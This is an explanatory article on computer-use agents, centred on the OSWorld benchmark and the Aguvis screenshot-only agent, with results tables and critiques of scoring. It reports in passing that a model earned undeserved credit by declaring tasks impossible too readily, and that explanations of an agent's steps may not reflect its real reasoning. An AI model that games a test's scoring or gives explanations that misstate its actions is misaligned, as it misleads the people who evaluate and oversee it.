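# Caiming Xiong's work on OSWorld and Aguvis: measuring and building agents that use computers

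## Caiming Xiong and agents that operate a computer

Caiming Xiong is a computer scientist who was for years one of the heads of AI research at Salesforce, a business software company. In 2024 he coauthored two papers with a group at the University of Hong Kong on computer-use agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks by operating software as a person would. OSWorld, from April, tests agents on 369 everyday tasks on a real computer. Aguvis, from December, is an agent that works only from screenshots.

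A computer-use agent can open a spreadsheet, change a cell and save the file, whereas an ordinary chatbot answers in text and leaves those steps to the user. Developers design most software for people, who use it through a graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons and menus on the screen. Another program can usually reach the same functions only if the developer has provided a separate channel for it. An agent that can use the GUI doesn't need that channel, and could in principle do most of what an office worker does at a desk. It could also make harmful mistakes, such as deleting the wrong folder, which is one reason researchers run these agents on virtual machines, simulated computers that they can wipe and restore.

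Yu Su wrote in *Computer Use* (2025) that in two years, agents that operate a computer had gone from a niche topic in academic research to an area where companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon compete.

### One cycle

One of the OSWorld tasks is to delete the cookies that Amazon has left in the Chrome browser. The request goes to a harness, the software around a model that feeds it screens, runs its actions and sets its limits. The harness passes the request to the model along with a view of the desktop. Suppose Chrome's settings page is already open. The model outputs a line of code, click(300, 540), which clicks the point 300 pixels from the left edge of the screen and 540 from the top. The harness runs the line, and Chrome responds as it would to a person's click. If the entry for privacy settings is at that point, the privacy page opens. The harness captures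 the new screen and sends it to the model, which outputs its next action.

In *OSWORLD*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had agents write their actions in Python, using pyautogui, a library that imitates a mouse and keyboard. An agent can move the pointer, click, drag, scroll, type text, and press a key or a combination such as Ctrl+C. It can also put these commands inside a loop, so that one action presses the same key twenty times. Besides these mouse and keyboard commands, the agent can use WAIT to let a slow program catch up, DONE to declare the task finished, and FAIL to declare it impossible. The cycle ends at DONE or FAIL, or when the agent reaches the step limit, which was 15 in the 2024 experiments.

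Victor Zhong, who co-authored OSWorld, uses an idea from the philosopher J. L. Austin to explain a model's click command to students. Some sentences describe the world ("The door is closed") and others change it ("I hereby resign"). In his lecture slides, Zhong puts the click command in the second group, as text that takes effect because the environment carries it out.

Xie and colleagues also describe the cycle mathematically as a partially observable Markov decision process, a standard model of acting on incomplete information. It has a set of states S, a set of observations O, a set of actions A, a transition function T: S × A → S and a reward function that scores the result. The state s_t is the full condition of the machine at step t, including every file, setting and running program. The agent sees only an observation o_t, which consists of the instruction and a view of the screen,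 and picks an action a_t. The machine then moves to the state s_{t+1} = T(s_t, a_t), and the agent receives a new observation o_{t+1}.

A screenshot may not show the computer's full state. A document may look finished on the screen while the file on disk is out of date, and one window may hide another. An agent that relies only on the latest screenshot can easily repeat a step or stop too early, so designers often also give the model a record of its earlier steps.

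### Planning, grounding and what the agent sees

Each action requires planning, which is deciding the next step towards the goal, and grounding, which is turning an intention such as "click Save" into the right place on the screen. An agent that looks for Amazon's cookies in Chrome's download list has made a planning error. If it heads for the privacy settings but clicks twenty pixels too low, the error is in grounding. The distinction matters for improving agents because more knowledge of Chrome won't make an agent's clicks more accurate. Xie and colleagues traced agents' failures in 2024 mainly to poor grounding and limited knowledge of how programs work.

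People ground without noticing it, so the skill is easy to underrate. Su called computer use a modern case of Moravec's paradox, the observation that things people do without effort can be harder for machines than things people find difficult. In 2025, AI systems were reaching gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad problems, but researchers had only begun to tackle computer use, which seems effortless to people.

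The difficulty of grounding depends on the view the agent gets. A screenshot shows what a person would see, including the mouse pointer and any open windows, and it works for any program that draws on the screen. But the agent has to find its target in the image and give its coordinates. A 4K screen has about 8.3 million pixels, and a button 30 pixels square covers about 1/9,000 of it.

The alternative is the accessibility tree, a text list of the elements on screen, with their names and positions, made for tools such as screen readers. If the tree lists a "Save" button and its position, grounding is little more than looking up the button. Xie and colleagues extract the tree with one tool on Ubuntu, a version of Linux, and another on Windows. An agent in OSWorld may get the screenshot, the tree or both.

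The tree has drawbacks too. It can be very long, with most of the text irrelevant to the task. It also depends on developers having labelled their buttons, and it helps little with the contents of a photograph in an image editor. According to *Multimodal agents*, a listener's notes on a lecture Xiong gave in 2025, web pages, phone apps and desktop systems each describe their elements in a different format, so the form in which an agent must express its actions changes too. These differences are the main argument for pure vision, the approach of Aguvis, in which the agent works only from screenshots. Two agents' scores on the same tasks are also hard to compare if only one of them had the tree.

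### Tests before OSWorld

Before 2024, researchers had two main ways to test agents that operate a computer. The easier one used recorded demonstrations. A person carries out a task while researchers record the sequence of screens and actions, called a trajectory. The researchers then show an agent the recorded screens and count how often it picks the same action as the person. Mind2Web, a collection of tasks on websites, is a well-known example of this approach. Nobody needs to run a live computer, and every agent faces exactly the same screens.

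This kind of scoring is flawed because software nearly always offers several ways to get the same result. Suppose the task is to make a heading bold, and the person in the recording selected the heading with the mouse and clicked the B button. An agent that selects it with the keyboard and presses Ctrl+B produces an identical document, but its actions don't match the recording. Xie and colleagues object that such scoring assumes a single solution for each task and so penalises other correct ones. Collecting more recordings helps only a little, because a task with five steps and three methods for each step already has 243 correct trajectories.

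Recordings can also make an agent look better than it is. The agent always sees the next screen of the demonstration, whatever action it chose, so its mistakes never affect later steps. An agent that picks the right action nine times in ten looks strong on such a test, but on a live machine it would finish only about 35% of ten-step tasks if a single wrong step were enough to ruin one. In real tasks, a person or an agent can often recover from a mistake, for example by pressing Undo, but a recording can't be used to measure that skill either.

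Interactive tests avoid these problems by letting the agent act and see what follows. MiniWoB++ did this with small practice web pages, and WebArena with working websites that researchers hosted themselves. Both were limited to the browser, and Xie and colleagues point out that the benchmarks' lists of permitted actions left out ordinary ones such as right-clicking, or Ctrl-clicking to select several items. Neither could test a task such as copying figures from an email into a spreadsheet and saving the result in a particular folder. OSWorld tests that kind of work on a full operating system, using scripts that inspect the computer afterwards, regardless of the steps the agent took.

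### Xiong's research and posts

Xiong earned bachelor's and master's degrees at Huazhong University of Science and Technology in China and finished a doctorate at the State University of New York at Buffalo in 2014. According to The Org's *Caiming Xiong*, his postdoctoral work at the University of California, Los Angeles, was on recognizing actions in video and on human-robot interaction. He then joined MetaMind, a deep-learning company, and later rose at Salesforce from director of AI research to senior vice president.

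His publications there cover many subjects. On an archived copy of his homepage, Xiong gives his interests as machine learning, language processing, computer vision, multimedia and recommendation, and lists a 2021 paper on Robustness Gym, a toolkit for evaluating language systems. Salesforce's page of his posts includes models for writing code, forecasting time series and handling long texts. The closest to computer use is xLAM, a family of models for function calling, in which a model acts by filling in the arguments of functions that a developer has defined. To create a calendar entry, an xLAM model might issue a command with the date, whereas a computer-use agent would open the calendar and click on the day. Function calling avoids the problem of grounding on the screen, but it works only where somebody has written the functions.

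When OSWorld appeared in April 2024, Xiong was probably vice president of AI Research and Applied AI, the title given in a Kisaco Research event biography that was online by that July. By March 2025 he was senior vice president for AI Research and Applied Research, according to the speaker details in *Lecture 07*, a web page of notes on his 2025 lecture. It is unclear which title he held when Aguvis came out in December 2024.

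Xiong has since left Salesforce. LabIndex's *Salesforce*, a directory page that cites no source for the date, puts his departure in early 2026. In May, The Next Web (2026) named him as a co-founder of Recursive Superintelligence, and a photograph in The Star's *Notable researchers join US$4bil effort to build self-improving AI* (2026) shows him at its San Francisco office on May 12. The new company has eight founders, and its chief executive, Richard Socher, is a former head of AI research at Salesforce.

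Recursive aims to build AI that improves itself with little or no human help. By May it had fewer than 30 employees and had raised more than $650 million at a valuation above $4 billion. In July it agreed to spend $410 million over several years on computing from Amazon Web Services, to run what Amazon's *Recursive signs $410 million multi-year collaboration with AWS to scale self-improving AI* (2026) describes as an automated AI research system. This is different from building an agent that fills in spreadsheets, but Xiong's move to Recursive isn't evidence of what he now thinks about computer use.

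### The Hong Kong collaboration and Xiong's part in it

Both 2024 papers were collaborations with the XLANG Lab, which Tao Yu leads at the University of Hong Kong. OSWorld also involved Carnegie Mellon University. OSWorld's first author is Tianbao Xie, and Salesforce's chief scientist, Silvio Savarese, is listed directly before Xiong. OSWorld appeared at NeurIPS 2024 and Aguvis at ICML 2025, both major machine learning conferences.

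Xiong is listed third from last among OSWorld's 17 authors and last among Aguvis's nine. In machine learning, the first author is usually the person who did most of the hands-on work, and the last is usually the senior researcher who supervised it. This suggests that OSWorld was chiefly a project of Yu's lab, with Xiong among several senior contributors, and that he had a larger supervisory role in Aguvis. But authors settle the order among themselves and may not follow this custom. The order also doesn't show who had the idea, who wrote which passage or who paid for the computing. For instance, nine of OSWorld's authors prepared the tasks and their scoring scripts by hand, but readers can't identify them from the order of names.

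The number of Xiong's papers is another reason for caution. A bibliography page, *Caiming Xiong*, lists at least 424 between 2009 and 2025, about 25 a year. Nobody does the daily work on that many projects, so much of his contribution was presumably choosing directions, advising and finding resources. But he stayed with the subject after 2024, coauthoring papers on grounding and on agents that mix clicking with programming.

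On March 17, 2025, Xiong gave a lecture on computer-use agents, "Multimodal Agents – From Perception to Action", for an open online course from the University of California, Berkeley. Two listeners published notes online. The notes are not transcripts, so their wording can't be attributed to him, but both sets say that agents need test environments that researchers can reconfigure and extend, large and varied training data, and a single model that combines vision, language, reasoning and action and can take in a long history. His examples were OSWorld for the environment, AgentTrek for the data and Aguvis for the model. AgentTrek turns web tutorials into example trajectories.

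The notes in *Multimodal agents* include the OSWorld scores that Xiong cited: about 12% for the previous year's best model, 22% for Anthropic's computer-use system and 38% for OpenAI's Operator, against 75% for people (72.36% in the OSWorld paper). They also include the remark that agents working from images performed poorly when the screen layout changed or the screen was cluttered. *Lecture 07* includes the observation that the intelligence of leading models was growing rapidly and already surpassed that of people in some respects. Neither set of notes contains a forecast of when computer-use agents would become dependable, and no interview in which Xiong gives one has been found.

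## OSWorld: how the test works and what it found

### One task from start to score

In the Amazon task, the user wants help "getting rid of all the tracking things that Amazon might have saved". The agent has to work out that this means cookies and find where Chrome keeps the setting.

Before the agent sees the request, a program on the host computer reads the task's configuration file and sets up a virtual machine. It starts the machine from a snapshot, a stored copy of a computer's complete state, so nothing an earlier agent did carries over. It then copies in any files the task needs and runs commands to open programs, resize windows or turn to a particular page. Many tasks begin partway through some work, with a document already open, because people often want help at that point. The 369 tasks have 302 different starting states. Xie and colleagues store most of this setup as commands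 because a separate snapshot for each task would take gigabytes.

The agent then repeatedly views the screen and acts, for at most 15 steps or 30 minutes. When it stops, the host may run a few final commands, such as saving a file, to make the result easier to read. One function fetches the relevant part of the machine's state, in this case Chrome's stored cookies, and another checks whether any of Amazon's remain. If none do, the agent scores 1. Xie and colleagues call this execution-based evaluation.

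The script checks different things in different programs. For a spreadsheet, it often compares the saved file with a correct copy. For Thunderbird, an email program, it reads the user's profile folder. For some tasks in the code editor VS Code, it runs an extension that the team wrote to report the editor's settings. If the right answer changes over time, as a researcher's citation count does, the script looks up the current value. Some scripts give a fraction of a point for partly finished work, so OSWorld's success rates are average scores. For example, one model's rate of 0.09% on 101 tasks represents a total of less than a tenth of a point.

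The scripts check little beyond the result the user asked for. An agent could complete a task, delete an unrelated file on the way and still get full marks. Xie and colleagues write that they found no efficient way to detect such side effects.

### The 369 tasks

All 369 tasks run on Ubuntu, mainly because copyright restricts what researchers can distribute for Windows and macOS. They cover Chrome, Thunderbird, VS Code, the VLC media player, the image editor GIMP, LibreOffice's word processor, spreadsheet and presentation programs, and basic tools such as the file manager. Of these tasks, 268 need only one program and 101 need several, for example to copy a table from an invoice on Google Drive into a spreadsheet. The team also adapted 43 tasks to Windows for a side experiment.

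Xie and colleagues found most of the single-program tasks in forums, tutorials and videos, and took 84 tasks from earlier benchmarks. They found too few examples online of tasks that combined programs, so they devised many of these themselves. Thirty tasks are impossible by design, and the correct response to them is FAIL. They are included because users sometimes ask for a feature that a program has dropped or never had.

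The work took about 1,800 hours over three months and produced 134 different scoring functions, compared with five in WebArena. For each task, two authors who hadn't prepared it tried it out, and the team spent over 400 hours on four rounds of checks. Eight of the tasks need a Google Drive account, which Google's security systems often block. OSWorld's guide to running the test therefore lets testers report scores on either 369 or 361 tasks, provided they state which.

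Most tasks are short. The median task takes six clicks, text entries or key presses, and about 12% take more than 20, according to an analysis cited in a 2025 review of OSWorld by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. The 15-step limit may have kept agents from finishing some of these longer tasks in 2024, although an agent can put several commands into one step. The lab behind OSWorld later made OSWorld 2.0, a separate test whose tasks take a skilled person a median of about 1.6 hours, according to Epoch AI.

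### People and models in 2024

To set a human baseline, Xie and colleagues gave every task to computer science students who had basic computer skills but hadn't seen the tasks or the software before. The students completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%), with a median time of 112 seconds. A significant number of tasks took 15 minutes or more. Under the same procedure, participants completed 88% of a sample of 100 WebArena tasks, with a median time of 35 seconds.

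The 72% figure measures how these students did, not the limit of what people can do. Someone who uses GIMP every week would presumably beat a student opening it for the first time, while an office worker without a technical background might do worse than the students. Some of the students' failures may also have come from faulty tasks.

The team then tested 26 combinations of model and input. The models came from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and others, and the four kinds of input were the accessibility tree, a screenshot, both together, and Set-of-Mark. Set-of-Mark draws numbered boxes around the elements in a screenshot, so the model can choose box 12 instead of working out coordinates. The table gives success rates, in percent, for the students and for the best model with each kind of input. GPT-4V is a version of GPT-4 that accepts images. "Everyday" covers Chrome, VLC and Thunderbird, and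 "professional" covers VS Code and GIMP.

| | Operating system | Office | Everyday | Professional | Several programs | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 75.00 | 71.79 | 70.51 | 73.47 | 73.27 | 72.36 |
| GPT-4, tree | 20.83 | 3.58 | 25.64 | 26.53 | 2.97 | 12.24 |
| GPT-4V, screenshot and tree | 16.66 | 6.99 | 24.50 | 18.37 | 4.64 | 12.17 |
| GPT-4V, Set-of-Mark | 8.33 | 8.55 | 22.84 | 14.28 | 6.57 | 11.77 |
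| Gemini Pro Vision, screenshot | 8.33 | 3.58 | 6.55 | 16.33 | 2.08 | 5.80 |

The students' success rates stay within five points of each other, while GPT-4's range from about 3% to 27%. Xie and colleagues infer that people and models may approach these tasks in quite different ways. The students' results varied more by program. They completed 80.85% of the presentation tasks but only 46.67% of the Thunderbird tasks, though Thunderbird has just 15 tasks, of which they completed seven. The models' results were still much more uneven. GPT-4 completed none of the 47 spreadsheet tasks, while the students completed 61.70% of them.

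Models did best where they could type a command instead of using the mouse. An agent could easily force-quit a frozen program from the command line, which many people find hard, but had trouble removing the highlighting from a document, which most people find easy. Longer tasks were harder for both models and people. With Set-of-Mark, GPT-4V completed 16.78% of the tasks that took a person under a minute and 4.59% of those that took over three minutes, while the students' rate fell from 84.91% to 49.57%.

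Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot raised GPT-4V's success rate from 5.26% to 12.17%, which fits the view that difficulty finding things on the screen was holding it back. But it lowered Gemini Pro Vision's from 5.80% to 3.48%. Given the tree's drawbacks, Xie and colleagues still expected agents to work from screenshots alone in the long run.

### Why the agents failed

Xie and colleagues examined 550 failed attempts by GPT-4V and found inaccurate mouse clicks in more than 75%. The comments in the agent's code often described a sensible plan, but the agent then clicked in the wrong place. Some agents kept clicking near the target until they ran out of steps. Others opened an advertisement or an unrelated window by accident and couldn't get back.

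The paper's other main explanation is that the models didn't know the software well. Xie and colleagues give the example of a request to reduce an image's brightness in GIMP, where they say the agent didn't know which menu to use. But in the printed log, the agent opened the Colors menu and looked for "Brightness-Contrast", which is the right command. It couldn't tell where the command was, so it guessed, assuming that menu items were 28 pixels apart. It opened the Shadows-Highlights dialog, cancelled, guessed again and got Exposure, then Color Balance, then Color Temperature. This looks more like a grounding failure than a gap in knowledge, though different readers of the log could classify it differently.

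Several smaller experiments varied GPT-4V's input. The tests of resolution and history used only 10% of the tasks, about 37, so a single task changes the result by nearly three percentage points.

- **Resolution.** With screenshots alone, success rose with resolution, up to the full 1920 by 1080 pixels. The model had to give coordinates for the full-size screen even when it saw a shrunken image, which may account for part of the effect. With Set-of-Mark, where it could name a box, shrinking the image to 768 by 432 improved the result, and halving it again made it worse.
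- **History.** The main experiments gave each model its three most recent observations and actions. With Set-of-Mark, which includes a text list of the elements, a longer history helped. With screenshots alone it didn't, and Xie and colleagues concluded that the models were poor at using a series of past images. Longer histories are also expensive: even after filtering, about 6,000 tokens (word fragments) are needed to fit a single tree in 90% of cases.
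- **Windows.** The team took 28 tasks on which the agent did fairly well, with a success rate of 50.79%, and moved the window, shrank it, or covered the screen with irrelevant programs. Success fell by 60% to 80%. That must be a relative fall, which would leave the agent at roughly 10% to 20%.

The last result is the most striking, because a person would hardly notice that a window had moved. Some of the drop may be because the team picked tasks that had gone well. The model's answers vary from run to run, so it would probably have done somewhat worse on those tasks on a second try anyway. But that is unlikely to explain such a large drop.

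The Windows experiment is much weaker evidence because it had only 43 tasks, and GPT-4V's score of 2.55% amounts to about one of them. GPT-4V scored 4.88% on Ubuntu, and Xie and colleagues take the correlation of 0.7 between the Ubuntu and Windows results as a sign that findings from one system carry over to the other.

Poor clicking may no longer be the main problem. In *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents*, Dong, Ma and colleagues (2026) re-examined 150 recorded failures from five tests, including 57 from OSWorld. They judged 122 to be real failures by the agent and looked for the earliest decisive mistake in each. Only 13.9% of these mistakes were execution or grounding errors, while 35.2% were planning errors. Another 39.3% came from not checking results, most often when the agent repeated an action that had no effect. These figures are only loosely comparable with those from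 2024, because Xie and colleagues counted every failure that contained a bad click, whether or not it was decisive, and most of the 2026 sample comes from web tests.

### An agent that always answers "impossible"

The 30 impossible tasks make low scores hard to interpret. According to OSWorld's *DesktopEnv Interface Documentation*, the scoring function gives 1 on an impossible task if the agent's last action was FAIL, and 0 otherwise. Ending an ordinary task with FAIL gives 0. So an agent that output FAIL on every task without looking at the screen would score 30/369, or 8.1%.

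The figure is calculated from the rule and the number of tasks, as Xie and colleagues didn't test such an agent. It is higher than 21 of their 26 results, including all six that used only screenshots. In GIMP, where 10 of the 26 tasks are impossible, the agent would score 38.5%, while the best real model reached 23.08%.

The real models weren't using this strategy, and their instructions told them not to give up easily, but some still did. Xie and colleagues noticed that Gemini Pro, working from screenshots, tended to output FAIL too readily and earned some undeserved credit. This may have helped Gemini Pro Vision get the best screenshot-only score, since it did far better in GIMP than in any other program.

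Separate scores for possible and impossible tasks would show how much of an agent's score comes from answering FAIL. The paper gives them only for GPT-4V with Set-of-Mark, which scored 16.67% on the impossible tasks and 13.34% on the rest. These scores can't both come from the run in the main results, because both are higher than that run's overall score of 11.77%. The problem matters less for stronger agents. If an agent scores 70%, at most about eight of those points can come from answering FAIL.

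### Repairs in 2025

By mid-2025, users of the test, including OpenAI, Anthropic and ByteDance, had reported about 300 problems. About ten people spent two months repairing it, and XLANG Lab's *Introducing OSWorld-Verified* (2025) describes what they found.

Many tasks had broken because the web had changed. One needed an export function that speedtest.net had since removed, and other sites blocked agents as bots. Some setups depended on timing. For example, a command to move the cursor down eight lines had no effect if the word processor was still loading. Some checking scripts rejected correct work. In a task to double-space the first two paragraphs of a document, the script accepted only one spacing for the empty line between them, though either was reasonable.

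A few tasks labeled impossible turned out to be possible. For example, the team had assumed that VS Code offered no way to make a certain change to its background, but an extension can do it. An agent would have scored 0 for finding this solution and 1 for giving up.

The maintainers rewrote scripts to accept several correct answers and to ignore small differences in colour or formatting. They replaced some blocked websites and made the setup wait for programs to load. They also moved testing to Amazon's cloud service, where up to 50 virtual machines can run at once. This cut a full test from more than ten hours to minutes. Teams can now have the maintainers run their agents on this platform. Previously, each team ran the test on its own machines, where a slow computer could lower the score, and some had altered tasks to get better results.

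XLANG Lab reports that it mostly changed the scoring scripts and left the instructions alone where it could, so that scores would stay comparable. Epoch AI found that the update had changed most of the instructions, and that about 10% had changed again afterwards. The two accounts are hard to reconcile, but under either, a rise in scores across July 2025 could partly reflect the repairs, because an unchanged agent scores higher when a script stops rejecting its correct work.

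### Errors that remain

Epoch AI studied the repaired version. One researcher classified all 361 tasks and a second checked a random sample. They found serious errors in about 10% of tasks, which they consider normal for an AI benchmark. Some scripts were too strict. One task asked for rental cars "from the 10th to the 11th of next month", but its script required pickup and return at noon, which the instruction didn't mention. Other scripts were too lax. In a task to zoom out of a spreadsheet shown at 260%, the script accepted any reduction, even to an unreadable 10%. Another 10% or so of tasks depend on live websites, so they may break again.

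Dong and colleagues also drew their OSWorld cases from the repaired version. Two AI models reviewed every recorded failure, and two groups of people reviewed all the cases where the models disagreed and some where they agreed. Across the five tests, 15.3% of the failure verdicts were wrong. For OSWorld, 10 of 57 were wrong, or 17.5%. In eight of these, the agent had solved the task in a way the script didn't recognise. The other two involved a task about the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery data.

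With so few cases, the true rate for OSWorld could plausibly be anywhere from about 10% to 29%. The four reviewers also disagreed. On the 104 cases they all judged, which included the hardest ones, the share each considered wrong ranged from 7.7% to 20.2%. But *VeriCUA* (2026), a paper on software that checks an agent's work by exploring the computer afterwards, gives similar evidence. In OSWorld, that software passed 28 attempts that the official script had failed, and the script was wrong in about 18 of them.

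These errors are large enough to affect comparisons between good agents. If an agent scored 60% and 14% of its recorded failures were really successes, as in eight of the 57 cases, its corrected score would be nearly 66%. A full correction could also lower the score, because Dong and colleagues didn't look for failed attempts that the scripts had passed.

Ambiguous instructions are harder to count. Epoch AI's two researchers disagreed about a task to align "the first textbox" on three slides. The instruction could mean moving the box or aligning the text inside it. One researcher thought the task hopelessly unclear, while the other guessed the intended answer. A good assistant should be able to make such guesses, but an agent can fail this task even if it knows the presentation program perfectly.

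A high score may also reflect less skill at using a GUI than the test's name suggests. Epoch AI estimates that an agent can complete about 15% of the tasks using only a terminal, a window for typed commands. In a further 30%, it can replace much of the clicking with typed commands and short programs. For instance, it can fill the blank cells of a spreadsheet by writing a few lines of Python that edit the file directly. Epoch AI saw Claude Sonnet 4 install Python packages for spreadsheet work during a task, although the harness included no special tool for running code.

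## Aguvis: an agent that works from screenshots alone

In *Aguvis*, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2024) set out to build an agent that could operate a website, a phone or a desktop computer using only screenshots, without relying on a company's closed model. They trained two versions, with 7 billion and 72 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and made the models and training data public.

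### The argument over screenshots

Many earlier agents read a text description of the interface, such as an accessibility tree or a web page's HTML. Xu and colleagues argue that this limits how well agents generalize and how efficiently they run, because descriptions differ between platforms and can be very long. *SeeClick* (2024), which introduced an earlier screenshot-only agent, points out that desktop programs sometimes provide no description at all. Qin, Ye and colleagues add in *UI-TARS* (2025) that reading the underlying code often requires system-level permissions and raises privacy concerns. The privacy argument is weaker than the others, because a screenshot also shows the model any private message that is open.

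Text has advantages too. *GUI-Eyes* (2026) notes that an agent that reads the code has direct access to the interface's internal state. An agent with only a screenshot may have to guess whether a pale button is disabled. The phone agent described in *GraphPilot* (2026) uses text to avoid the overhead of processing images.

Both camps claim to be more efficient, and which is right probably depends on the length of the screen's text description. Aguvis's training examples could hold at most 8,192 tokens. OSWorld's agents sometimes had to handle accessibility trees of 6,000 tokens, which would fill nearly three-quarters of that limit, but a simple phone screen might need only a few hundred.

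### Commands and training data

Xu and colleagues started from Qwen2-VL, an open model from Alibaba that accepts images and text. Like the agents in OSWorld, Aguvis outputs pyautogui commands. The training data came from existing collections that recorded actions in different ways, so the team converted them all to pyautogui commands. A tap on a phone and a click on a website are then written the same way, so training on one can help with the other.

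Some devices need actions that a mouse and keyboard don't cover, such as pressing a phone's Home button. For these, the developer lists extra functions in the prompt, and the model can call them like any other command. This and most of the training details below come from CraftWarmAI's *Aguvis* (2024), a Chinese blog post that goes through the paper.

The first training stage teaches grounding. The model sees a screenshot and a short instruction, and has to output the command that acts on the right element. XLang NLP Lab's *aguvis-stage1* includes data from SeeClick and OmniACT, another collection of interface tasks. One screenshot can supply many grounding exercises, so the team packed several into each training example. In one comparison, this cut training from six GPU hours to one and raised accuracy on web pages from 73.3% to 76.8%.

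The second stage teaches planning with recordings of whole tasks. Most of these recordings contain only screens and actions, without the reasons for each step. Xu and colleagues had GPT-4o, a closed model from OpenAI, write the missing reasoning. They checked a sample and found that 86.7% of the explanations fitted both the action and the overall goal. Another 7.8% were affected by unnecessary actions in the recordings, and in the remaining 5.5% GPT-4o misunderstood the action's purpose.

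The 72B model took 30 hours of grounding training and six hours of planning training on 16 machines. The team left Qwen2-VL's image encoder unchanged and limited images to 1280 by 720 pixels. If they kept this limit when testing Aguvis on OSWorld, the model saw fewer than half the pixels of the full 1920 by 1080 screen, which would have made small icons harder to find.

Hugging Face's *Smol2Operator* describes training a small GUI agent on both Aguvis datasets, after converting their commands to a single naming scheme. The need for this conversion suggests that Aguvis's format was less uniform than Xu and colleagues intended.

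### One step with the inner monologue

Before each action, Aguvis can write what Xu and colleagues call an inner monologue. It has three parts: a description of the screen, a thought about what to do, and an instruction for the next step. One of the examples on the project page is a request to export a document as a PDF and keep the file name. A first step might look like this (the wording and coordinates are invented for illustration):

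> Observation: A document is open in LibreOffice Writer. The menu bar is at the top of the window.
>
> Thought: The user wants a PDF with the same file name. The export command should be in the File menu, so I need to open that first.
>
> Instruction: Click the File menu.
>
> Action: pyautogui.click(x=0.05, y=0.06)

The coordinates here are fractions of the screen, so the click lands 5% of the way across and 6% of the way down.

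The instruction is where planning ends and grounding begins, so another model can write it and leave Aguvis to find the target.

Aguvis has one mode in which the prompt forces it to write the monologue first and another in which it can choose to skip it. According to CraftWarmAI, forcing the monologue reduced grounding errors by 20%. This is a little surprising because the monologue mainly helps with planning, but a clear instruction may make the target easier to identify.

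Later work found more mixed results from reasoning before acting. UI-TARS, an agent from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, also writes a thought before each action. Qin and colleagues tested its 7B model with and without these thoughts. On three tests that resembled its training data, thinking first made the model slightly worse when it had one attempt at each step, because it sometimes referred to objects that weren't there. Thinking first helped when the model could generate 16 or 64 candidate answers per step. It also clearly helped on AndroidWorld, a set of phone tasks for which the model had no matching training data.

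They also point out that when a model already knows the right action, its explanation can fit the action on the surface without containing the reasoning that would lead to it. To avoid this, they had an early version of UI-TARS write thoughts and actions without seeing the answer, and kept the thoughts that led to the correct action. Xu and colleagues checked GPT-4o's explanations against the recorded actions, but that check wouldn't necessarily catch the problem.

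This also matters for safety, because a person could read the monologue and stop a harmful step before the harness carries it out, but only if it reliably describes what the agent will do next. The abstract, lay summary and project page for Aguvis present it as a way to raise productivity and don't discuss risks.

### Results on single steps

The SeeClick team created ScreenSpot to test grounding on phones, desktops and the web. An answer is correct if the point the model picks falls inside the target element. In Qin and colleagues' January 2025 comparison, GPT-4o scored 18.3% and the original Qwen2-VL 55.3%. Aguvis-7B scored 84.4% and Aguvis-72B 89.2%, ahead of Anthropic's computer-use system at 83.0%. Aguvis-G-7B, apparently the 7B model after the grounding stage only, scored 81.8%, so most of the gain over Qwen2-VL seems to have come from that stage. Icons were harder than text; on desktops,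 Aguvis-7B found 93.8% of the text targets but only 67.1% of the icons.

Grounding was further from solved than these scores suggest. Models scored far lower on ScreenSpot-Pro, which uses high-resolution screens from 23 professional applications. OS-Atlas-7B, a similar model, scored 82.5% on ScreenSpot but only 18.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, and even UI-TARS-72B reached only 38.1%. Qin and colleagues don't list Aguvis on this test.

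Multimodal-Mind2Web and AndroidControl use recorded demonstrations, so they share the weaknesses of that method. On Multimodal-Mind2Web, Aguvis-72B got 64.0% of steps right for new tasks on familiar websites, 56.5% on unfamiliar websites and 58.2% in unfamiliar subject areas. Anthropic's system scored 53.5%, 47.7% and 56.4%.

On AndroidControl, Aguvis was less accurate when it had to plan the steps itself. Aguvis-72B got 84.4% of steps right when the test supplied an instruction for each step, and 66.4% when it supplied only the overall goal. Aguvis-7B fell by a similar amount, from 80.5% to 61.5%. OS-Atlas-7B did better than either in both settings, with 85.2% and 71.2%.

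Xu and colleagues also trained versions of Aguvis without one of the training stages. CraftWarmAI reports that leaving out the planning stage lowered the step success rate more than leaving out the grounding stage. That isn't surprising, since the planning data also contain clicks, while the grounding data contain no multi-step tasks.

### Results on whole tasks, and who did the planning

The project page for *Aguvis* gives OSWorld success rates of 14.79% for the 7B model and 10.26% for the 72B model. The smaller model scored higher because it had help. Qin and colleagues' comparison shows that GPT-4o did the planning for that result, while the 72B model worked alone. The same comparison includes results on AndroidWorld, which has 116 tasks in 20 phone apps. The table gives success rates in percent.

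| Planning | Grounding | OSWorld | AndroidWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 5.0 | 34.5 (with Set-of-Mark) |
| GPT-4o | Aguvis-7B | 14.8 | 37.1 |
| GPT-4o | Aguvis-72B | 17.0 | not listed |
| Aguvis-72B | Aguvis-72B | 10.3 | 26.1 |

On OSWorld, letting Aguvis-7B find the targets nearly tripled GPT-4o's score. This fits the finding from the original OSWorld experiments that poor clicking was holding agents back. But Aguvis-72B's score fell from 17.0% with GPT-4o planning to 10.3% when it did its own planning. Aguvis was therefore much better than GPT-4o at grounding but worse at planning. On AndroidWorld, Aguvis's grounding brought only a small gain, perhaps because Set-of-Mark's numbered boxes had already made it easier for GPT-4o to pick targets.

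Xu and colleagues describe Aguvis as, to their knowledge, the first fully autonomous pure-vision agent to work without closed models. Only the 10.26% result on OSWorld and the 26.1% on AndroidWorld support that claim, because the higher scores depend on GPT-4o. GPT-4o also wrote the explanations used to train Aguvis, so the agent can run without closed models but was not trained without them.

Aguvis-72B's score of 10.26% is low even for 2024. An agent that declared every OSWorld task impossible would get 8.1%. Aguvis-72B wasn't simply doing that, at least in the image editor GIMP, where it got credit for only three of the 26 tasks even though 10 are impossible. With GPT-4o planning, Aguvis-7B got credit for nine GIMP tasks, and some of those may have been correct answers of "impossible". Neither version was good at tasks that needed several programs. Aguvis-7B with GPT-4o scored 5.58%, and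 Aguvis-72B alone scored 3.60%.

Xu and colleagues also tested Aguvis on Mind2Web-Live, which uses live websites, and measured the cost in dollars per successful step. The lay summary of *Aguvis* calls the agent "significantly more efficient than previous methods".

### Later agents that work from screenshots

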